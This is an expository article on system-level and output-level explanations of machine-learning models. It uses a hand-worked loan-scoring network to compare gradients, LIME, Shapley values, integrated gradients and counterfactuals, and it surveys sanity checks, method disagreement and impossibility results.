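# Levels of explanation for machine-learning models: the whole system and its individual outputs

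## What are the two levels at which a model can be explained?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. A training procedure fits the model's rule to examples, so programmers do not write it by hand. In large models, the result is millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Engineers, regulators and the people whose applications a model scores therefore ask for explanations, but they often mean different things by "explanation".

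A system-level explanation describes how a model behaves in general, based on its architecture, parameters or training. An output-level explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, a bank's risk officer who wants to know how a scoring model treats debt needs a system-level explanation, while a customer who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs an output-level one.

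### The parts of a model

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) breaks it into five parts. The first is a system in the world, S, such as a population of borrowers who do or do not repay. A dataset D is a sample from S that pairs inputs x with known answers y. A model M computes a function F, which gives a predicted output ŷ for every possible input. An optimization procedure O adjusts M until F fits D closely. Developers then test F on examples kept out of the fitting to see whether it works on new cases.

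F is only the input-output profile, while M is the machinery that computes it. M consists of an architecture and parameters. The architecture is the fixed design, which specifies the layers, their connections and the operations they perform. The parameters are the numbers learned during training, such as the weights and biases of a neural network.

*Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that researchers use "model" loosely for a training algorithm, a single predictor, or a whole family of predictors. An architecture defines a family, and a full set of parameters specifies one predictor in it. People who want an explanation usually have that single predictor in mind, and that is what "model" means here.

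### A loan-scoring network

A network small enough to work through on paper illustrates these parts. It takes two inputs, income x1 and debt x2, both in units of 10,000 euros. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, hold intermediate values between the input and the output. Each applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)

score = h1 − 2·h2 − 1

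The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0. The network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases leading into the hidden units, and two weights and a bias leading into the score. The weight from income to h2 is 0. These parameters are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic short, whereas a real lender would get them by running an optimization procedure on records of past loans.

The value of h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt. The value of h2 is the part of the debt above 20,000 euros, which counts double against the applicant. Every applicant starts from −1. Three example applicants illustrate how this works.

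| Applicant | Income x1 | Debt x2 | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Refused |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Approved |
| Cal | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refused |

Ana and Cal are both refused, but for different reasons, so an explanation of Ana's refusal would be false of Cal's. Ana's small surplus adds half a point to her score, and the part of her debt above 20,000 euros subtracts a full point. Cal has no surplus and no debt above the threshold, so his score is just the starting −1.

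"Why did Ana score −1.5?" is an output-level question about this network. "How does debt affect the score across all possible applicants?" is a system-level question, and it has no single-number answer because the effect varies between applicants. Another 1,000 euros of debt would lower Ana's score by 0.3 and Ben's by 0.1, and would not change Cal's.

That could not happen with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Räz (2024) observes in *ML interpretability* that linear models are the only ones whose local shape is also their global shape. An applicant who learned how an extra 1,000 euros of debt changes her score under a linear model would know how it changes everyone's. The ReLU operations allow that effect to differ between applicants, and most models in current use are nonlinear in some similar way.

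### What explains, and what it explains

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In a stock example that Räz repeats, the explanandum is that a window shattered and the explanans is that somebody threw a rock at it. That explanans cites a cause, but others are statistical or mathematical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the start of the modern debate to Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarizes the model as explaining a phenomenon by deducing it from general laws and the conditions of the case. Critics found serious faults in the theory, and no successor has won general agreement.

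In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez writes that an explanation in machine learning can address either a single prediction or the whole function that the trained model performs. He adds that most philosophical theories of explanation deal with single facts or events, so they suit a case like Ana's refusal. A whole model, with its infinitely many input-output pairs, is more like a law of nature, and Hempel and Paul Oppenheim conceded in 1948 that explaining laws "presents peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present." Páez thinks the situation is no better today. There is therefore much less philosophical literature to draw on at the system level than at the output level.

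Two people can explain the same thing (the explanandum) using very different materials (the explanans). Räz therefore classifies explanations by both, using the form "explanans → explanandum". The idea comes from mathematics, where one introduces a function by stating what it takes in and what it gives out. This narrows down what the function could be without determining it. Similarly, an explanation's type specifies which parts of machine learning it connects, but not its content.

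The type M → ŷ explains one output from the trained model without considering its training. Most methods in explainable AI are of this type, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that an output depends on most. The type {M, O} → F explains properties of the learned function from the model together with its training. Räz's example is research that follows a network through the phases of its learning to find out why it generalizes. The type {D′, F} → F is for an investigator who can only feed in new data D′ and observe the outputs. For the loan network, the scheme gives questions like these.

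| Type | Question about the loan network | Level |
|---|---|---|
| M → ŷ | How did the weights turn Ana's income and debt into −1.5? | Output |
| M → F | How do the two hidden units shape the treatment of debt? | System |
| {M, O} → F | Why would training on past loans produce a penalty above 20,000 euros? | System |
| {D′, F} → F | What pattern appears in the scores of 1,000 invented applicants? | Neither: it covers the whole function, but uses no architecture, parameters or training |

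Separating M from F matters even in a network this small. Suppose an engineer doubles both weights leading into h1 and halves the weight leading out of it. Every possible applicant still gets the same score, so the new network has the same F as the original but a different M. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by testing them from outside, yet a step-by-step account of one would be wrong about the other.

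Under this scheme, information about a model's insides can also be useful to people subject to its decisions. Rhys Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety-assurance programme at the University of York, assigns explanations of the whole model mainly to developers and explanations of single decisions to end users. This seems right as a rough guide to who asks what. But Räz argues that although the explanandum for people subject to a decision is an output, the best explanans may still include M and O. Ana has no interest in h2 for its own sake, but she may well want to know that debt above 20,000 euros counts double, which is recorded in the parameters. She could also have found this by trial and error with two inputs, but probably not with several hundred.

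Knowing a model's parameters does not explain the model, however. Researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly and can compute its output for any input, but the network is still hard to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field they discuss, try to explain a network by finding the internal parts that carry out its computation. Räz similarly points out that, for a single output, the full history of the model up to that prediction contains every relevant fact but is far too large for anyone to grasp. An explanation at either level therefore has to be shorter than the thing it explains.

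Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use "system-level" in another sense, common in work on language models, where the system is the network plus the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each next word and any tools the network can call. They call explanations of the network alone "model-level". A model-level explanation can be system-level or output-level as defined above, depending on whether it concerns the network's general behavior or one of its outputs.

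### Global and local, white box and black box

Two other pairs of terms run close to the system/output distinction, and writers often treat them as the same thing.

The terms global and local describe how much of a model's behavior an explanation covers. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a global explanation as one that gives insight into a model's behavior in general, and a local explanation as one that covers an individual prediction. A global explanation is usually also a system-level one, but a global surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one over all its inputs, is an exception. For example, someone who had never seen the loan network's weights could submit a thousand invented applications and fit a short decision tree to the decisions. The tree would be a global explanation but not a system-level one, because nothing in it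 would come from the network's architecture, parameters or training. One could also put Ana's figures into the tree and read off a reason for her refusal, a use of surrogate trees that Páez discusses. He warns that this sacrifices accuracy, since a surrogate never matches its original perfectly.

Explanations also vary in how many inputs they cover. Global methods become "regional" when an analyst applies them to a subset of the data, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. In the loan network, the parameters imply that h2 is 0 for every applicant with debt of at most 20,000 euros, so the lender approves these applicants exactly when their income exceeds their debt by 10,000 euros or more. This statement is regional but still system-level, and it does not cover Ana because her debt is above 20,000 euros.

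The terms "white box" and "black box" describe access to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access is access to the system's weights, activations (the values its internal units take) and gradients (the rates at which its output changes). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and documentation. In Räz's terms, access limits what an explanation can draw on (the explanans) but doesn't determine what it explains (the explanandum). Working out Ana's score on paper, for example, required white-box access and explained one output.

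### Transparency in Lipton and Creel

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) draws a third distinction, between transparency and post hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a trained model through captions, pictures, similar examples or local approximations, which often do not show how it works.

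Lipton further divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but for deep networks nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

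In Räz's scheme, simulatability and decomposability concern M and algorithmic transparency concerns O, so all three are mostly system-level properties. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) similarly equates simulatability with a global understanding of the whole model and decomposability with a global understanding of its parts. The loan network meets both criteria even though it is a neural network. Lipton anticipated such cases, arguing that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

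Lipton's division between transparency and post hoc explanation does not exactly match the division between system and output. A small decision tree is transparent, but the path from its root to one leaf explains a single prediction. There are also post hoc methods that explain the network in general, such as finding the images that most strongly activate one unit of a trained network. Lipton called his division useful for organizing the field but "not absolute."

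Lipton's terms are still in use, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three properties, but it defines a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A deep network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, but it does not meet Lipton's.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, finds an ambiguity in simulatability that bears on the two levels. Stepping through the calculation for one input shows how the model produced that output, but it may show very little about the rest of the model. Creel asks whether a program would count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace were the one that immediately produces an error message. She concludes that the transparency of single predictions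 is separate from that of the whole model, and that neither can substitute for the other.

Creel instead divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code realizes that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Each can occur without the others. In Räz's scheme, functional transparency corresponds roughly to F and structural transparency to the inner workings of M. Run transparency includes the data and also the hardware, which has no letter in the scheme.

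Creel's examples show that run transparency is not the same as the output level. She classes LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple linear model to a classifier's behavior near one input, as partial functional transparency because it gives the high-level logic of that decision. She counts a visualization study as run transparency, although its result is about the classifier in general. In that study, Google researchers generated images of what their classifier had learned to label "dumbbell," and the images had human arms in them, which pointed to a fault in the training photographs. Räz, in *ML interpretability*, uses a narrower notion, functional interpretability, which covers only the behavior of the predictor as a whole.

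Run transparency does reveal problems that are easy to miss at both levels, such as a wrong input. Suppose a clerk types Ben's debt as 10 instead of 1. Then h1 is 0, h2 is 8, the score is −17 and the lender refuses a loan it should have approved. Studying the nine parameters would not reveal the mistake. An output-level explanation that took the input for granted would correctly attribute the refusal to a debt of 100,000 euros, but would miss the typing error. Räz counts the question "which input produced this output?" as a request for a partial explanation, and asking it in Ben's case would reveal the error.

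## How is one output explained?

Most explanations of a single output are either feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the output, or counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output. Researchers also use rules with stated coverage and precision, provably sufficient reasons and, for language models, the model's own written reasoning. Five well-known attribution and counterfactual methods can be worked by hand on the loan network, and they do not all produce the same explanation for Ana.

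### Gradients

A gradient gives the rate of change for each feature, with the others held fixed. Both of Ana's hidden units are above 0, so for applicants close to her the score is x1 − 3·x2 + 3, and her gradient is (1, −3). The −3 corresponds to the earlier result that another 1,000 euros of debt would lower her score by 0.3 points, and the 1 means that another 1,000 euros of income would raise it by 0.1.

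Cal's gradient is (0, 0) because both hidden units are at 0 for him, and small changes to his income or debt leave them there. An income of 25,000 euros instead of 10,000 would get him approved, so it would be wrong to read the gradient as a list of what matters and conclude that the network ignored both features.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an even smaller example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. They conclude that gradients violate sensitivity, a condition they say every attribution method should meet. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline (a reference input) differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.

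For an image, the gradient gives one number per pixel, and these numbers form a saliency map. Two common variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient for each feature by that feature's value.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs only black-box access. To build its local linear model, the procedure first splits the input into parts that a person would recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then switches off random subsets of those parts, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a short linear formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes

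L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input and z′ is its on/off description. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input x grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words or patches in the formula.

Numbers such as income have no natural "off" state, so an analyst can sample nearby values instead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) does this by drawing samples from a bell curve around each input. If every sample lies within 3,500 euros of Ana, the network is exactly linear there and LIME returns 1 for income and −3 for debt, the same as her gradient. A wider neighborhood of four equally weighted samples, 20,000 euros above and below Ana on each feature, gives 0.625 and −1.875,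 and neither width is the correct one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, with classifiers that used at most ten words from any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found over 90% of them. The researchers also identified cases LIME cannot handle. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because every patch is sepia.

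### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. In machine learning, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline.

The baseline is an applicant with an income of 20,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, written (2, 1) in units of 10,000 euros. Mixing this applicant's figures with Ana's gives four scores.

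| | Debt 1 (baseline) | Debt 2.5 (Ana) |
|---|---|---|
| Income 2 (baseline) | 0 | −2 |
| Income 3 (Ana) | 1 | −1.5 |

Switching income to Ana's value adds 1 point if it is done first and 0.5 if it is done after debt. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so income gets +0.75. Switching debt subtracts 2 points if it is done first and 2.5 if it is done second, so debt gets −2.25. The two values sum to −1.5, which is the difference between Ana's score and the baseline's.

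If the baseline is Ben, at (3, 1), income gets 0 because he earns the same as Ana, and debt gets −2.5. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares Ana with a lower-paid applicant and the second compares her with Ben. A customer told only that income counted for 0 might think the lender had ignored it.

With d features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

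The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present".

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that only one way of dividing an output among the features has three properties. The shares must add up to the output (local accuracy), absent features must get nothing (missingness), and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). The proof assumes a fixed rule for what "absent" means, but several such rules are possible.

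Lundberg and Lee define an absent feature by averaging over the values it tends to take given the features that are present. They then simplify the calculation by treating features as independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), calls these the conditional and interventional versions and notes that they agree only when the features are independent. If indebted applicants clustered in one postcode, the conditional version could attribute part of Ana's refusal to her postcode even if the postcode had no effect on the network's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that found large conditional attributions to completely irrelevant features. The interventional version usually averages over many baselines. Averaging equally over (2, 1) and Ben gives Ana 0.375 for income and −2.375 for debt.

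Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so software has to approximate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, uses LIME's regression with weights chosen so that the fitted formula gives those values.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to repair the flat-region fault in Cal's case. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature traveled:

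IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Against the baseline (2, 1), Cal now gets about −0.67 for income and −0.33 for debt, which add up to −1, the difference between his score and the baseline's. The line from the baseline to Cal starts where the network responds to both features and later enters the flat region.

Integrated gradients give Ana +1 for income and −2.5 for debt. Her Shapley values were +0.75 and −2.25 against the same baseline, because that calculation includes an applicant with Ana's debt and the baseline's income, for whom debt exceeds income and h1 is 0. The straight line used by integrated gradients never passes through such a case. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same kind of disagreement with the function min(x1, x2), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x1, the smaller number, while Shapley values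 attribute half to each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. In their original case for integrated gradients, they claimed it was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four corrected versions.

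Gradients, Shapley values and integrated gradients all depend only on the function a network computes. The rescaled version of the loan network, with different weights but the same scores, would therefore get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage and criticize two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, for lacking it. But because these attributions depend only on the function, they reveal nothing about the network's internal structure.

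### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input instead of listing shares. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes the standard format from Wachter and colleagues, which gives the score, the values that led to it, and other values that would have led to a different score. With everything else unchanged, Ana would be approved with a debt of 20,000 euros or an income of 45,000 euros. Cal would need an income of 25,000 euros or no debt.

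If both features can change, Ana has infinitely many other options. The closest by straight-line distance is an income of 31,500 euros and a debt of 20,500. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that even one method can return several valid counterfactuals for one case, so whoever supplies the explanation can pick a convenient one. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing its debt penalty could truthfully tell Ana only about income.

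Buijsman's deeper objection is that a counterfactual explains only if it suggests a sound general rule, and people may infer the wrong one. Ana might conclude that the lender requires an income of at least 45,000 euros, even though it approved Ben with an income of 30,000.

The five methods can now be set side by side, with Shapley values and integrated gradients measured against (2, 1).

| Method | Question | Ana (income, debt) | Cal (income, debt) |
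|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change with a tiny change in each feature? | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, narrow sampling | Which short linear formula best imitates the model nearby? | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | How much of the gap to the baseline does each feature add, averaged over all orders? | 0.75, −2.25 | −0.75, −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of that gap builds up through each feature on a straight line from the baseline? | 1, −2.5 | −0.67, −0.33 |
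| Counterfactual | What change would reverse the decision? | Income 4.5 or debt 2 | Income 2.5 or debt 0 |

### Do the explanations depend on what the model learned?

Nobody can check attributions for a large image classifier by hand, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

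In their main test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step. They randomized the largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, in 17 steps, and also tested smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. In a second test, they retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

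Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backward through the network, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that needs no training.

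In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. When signs were taken into account, the rank correlation between the original and new maps (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

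Later work partly confirmed and partly limited these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomization. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed the randomization test on these pictures, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for a randomized one. A method's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be due as much to the photographs as to the method.

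Researchers were still running the tests in 2026, with varied results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reinitialized the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier. The maps from one of its methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed on two measures of similarity (0.99 and about 1.00) but changed clearly on a third (0.45 to 0.56). In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization, which looks like a failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A method can therefore pass on one measure and fail on another, and smooth maps will look alike on some measures whatever they show. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which tested explanations of the weather model Aurora, every method's map collapsed once the whole network was random. The paper says that an attribution must pass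 to be trustworthy, but that passing does not establish scientific validity, which seems the right way to use these checks.

### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named conflicts between explanation methods the "disagreement problem". For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, they interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

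The team then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) on four datasets covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For a neural network that scored defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely over large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001) over single pixels.

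On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This would be expected if the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreements to how a method removes features and how it divides effects that features produce jointly.

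Practitioners mostly lacked a systematic way to choose between conflicting explanations of the same output. In an online study, 14 respondents said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favorite algorithm, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two mentioned measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

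### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what a person can infer about a model from an attribution alone. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the gap between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. For a reasonably flexible class of models, no test based on such an attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case at telling whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output near the input being explained.

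The proof changes the model away from the input being explained. Suppose the lender adds a third hidden unit that subtracts 3 points for every 10,000 euros by which debt falls below 20,000. This rule is perverse, but it doesn't affect anyone with Ana's debt, so her score is still −1.5 and more debt still lowers it at the same rate. The baseline applicant's score drops from 0 to −3. Ana's Shapley values become +0.75 for income and +0.75 for debt, so debt now has a positive share even though more of it would lower her score. This happens because completeness requires the attributions to account for the score at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. The plain gradient does not have this problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is fully reliable for detecting sensitivity to small enough changes.

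Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real models, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they compared each attribution with how the model's output changed when they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because the experiment treated single pixels as features, and few people would ask about one pixel.

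An alternative is to query the model repeatedly. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Other authors have stated the theorem too broadly. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but it applies only to methods that are complete and linear. Separate results concern other weaknesses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) holds that when features are correlated,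 no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, SHAP's ranking of two features with equal effects flipped close to half the time. *VARSHAP* (2025) accepts the criticism of distant baselines and proposes a more local, variance-based alternative to SHAP.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues give the most general result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is a differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree. The same explanations become informative if we also know a limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum slope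 or tree depth.

In the loan network, Ana could reason from her gradient that she needs 1.5 points, that each 10,000 euros of debt takes off 3 points, and that paying off 5,000 euros will therefore get her approved. She would be right, because that slope holds down to a debt of 20,000 euros. Cal could conclude from his gradient that nothing will ever help him, and he would be wrong. Neither can tell how far their gradient holds without knowing something about the network as a whole.

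### Faithful answers and mistaken readings

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and that it is usually wrong to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each correctly answers a question defined by choices such as the baseline, the path or the neighborhood. They want every study to report those choices. On this view, Ana's +0.75 for income is faithful, but it would be a mistake to read it as advice. Günther and colleagues also blame the setup rather than "bad" algorithms, but they conclude that local explanations are too limited a tool for arbitrarily complex models.

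The reply is sound but limited, because specialists make the mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer-trial eligibility rules in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is not valid in general, though it may have been right in this case. Buijsman cites an experiment in which users generalized from several Shapley explanations, usually incorrectly.

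The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with machine-learning training. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

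Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a larger, randomized test in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, with 1,058 online participants who guessed people's ages from photographs. People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and by 8.4 when they saw a model's prediction. Adding an accurate saliency map, made with integrated gradients, brought the error to 8.0, compared with 8.5 for a map from a faulty model and 8.7 for a random map that ignored the face. The differences between the maps were not statistically significant, and the bad maps did not significantly reduce trust in the model. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, against 5.37 for the accurate ones. The husky study used trained readers and a fault that was easy to see, so its result is probably weak evidence of how a loan applicant would cope with a misleading attribution.

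## What can be explained from the architecture and the parameters?

The lender's engineers have the network, so they can work out over what range of inputs Ana's and Cal's gradients hold. The architecture limits which functions the network can compute, whatever its weights, and the parameters determine which of those it does compute. To find out why it computes that function, the engineers have to look at its training.

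### What the architecture settles before training

The engineers can work out some of the loan network's behaviour from its design, before training sets its nine parameters. Each ReLU unit has one straight boundary and outputs 0 on one side and a weighted sum of income and debt on the other. Two boundaries divide applicants into at most four groups, and within each group the score is linear. If an applicant's income stays fixed while her debt grows, the effect of another euro of debt on her score can therefore change at most twice, whatever the training data.

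This design leaves open whether income helps. If the weight on h1 were −1 instead of 1, some applicants would lose points for earning more. An engineer can rule that out by building the signs into the design:

h1 = ReLU(p²·x1 − q²·x2 + r)

h2 = ReLU(s²·x2 − t²·x1 + u)

score = a²·h1 − b²·h2 + c

Training can set these nine letters to any numbers, but their squares are never negative. More income can therefore never lower h1, which counts for the applicant, or raise h2, which counts against her. So more income never lowers the score, and by the same reasoning more debt never raises it. Engineers call such a network monotone. The loan network belongs to this family, with t = r = 0, u = −2, c = −1, b² = 2 and the other four letters equal to 1.

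The argument extends to any number of layers, provided that no activation function decreases and the signs along every path from income to the score multiply to a plus. However, a monotone network cannot fit a pattern in which higher earners repay less often, even if the pattern is real. The guarantee also covers only the direction of an effect. With a = b = 0, every applicant gets the score c, so the network is monotone but cannot distinguish between applicants. Stronger guarantees, such as a limit on how fast the score can change, require knowing the parameters as well as the architecture.

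Image networks often have a different built-in property. In a convolutional layer, as Kästner and Crook describe in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), small filters slide over the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a bias, at each position. The weights are the same everywhere. For a single row of pixels x and a filter with two weights, the output at position i is

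yᵢ = w₀·xᵢ + w₁·xᵢ₊₁

If the picture moves one pixel to the right, position i holds the old value xᵢ₋₁, and the output there becomes w₀·xᵢ₋₁ + w₁·xᵢ, which is the old yᵢ₋₁. So the output also moves one pixel to the right. With weights −1 and 1, for example, the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 gives 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, and the shifted row 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0 gives 0, 0, 5, 0, −5.

This property, translation equivariance, holds for all values of w₀ and w₁. If a filter responds to an edge in one corner of an image, it also responds to the same edge in the middle, without any need for a separate test. The exceptions are the borders of the image and any layer that keeps only every second value, because a one-pixel shift makes that layer keep the values it previously dropped. Since the property also holds for random weights, we can't infer from it what a particular filter responds to.

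Monotone and convolutional designs explain something about a network because they rule out some functions. Universal approximation theorems, the best-known results about what networks can express, instead show how wide a range of functions networks can approximate. An early one, which Räz discusses, shows that networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) activations can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. He calls this a "how-possibly" explanation because it explains how a network could recognize animals or score loans at all.

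It does not explain why a given network does so. The proofs do not choose weights the way training does, so they do not guarantee that training will find the right ones. Early proofs also needed a number of parameters that grew exponentially with the size of the input. More simply, a wide enough network could approximate the loan rule or its exact opposite, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either one.

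### The loan network's four regions

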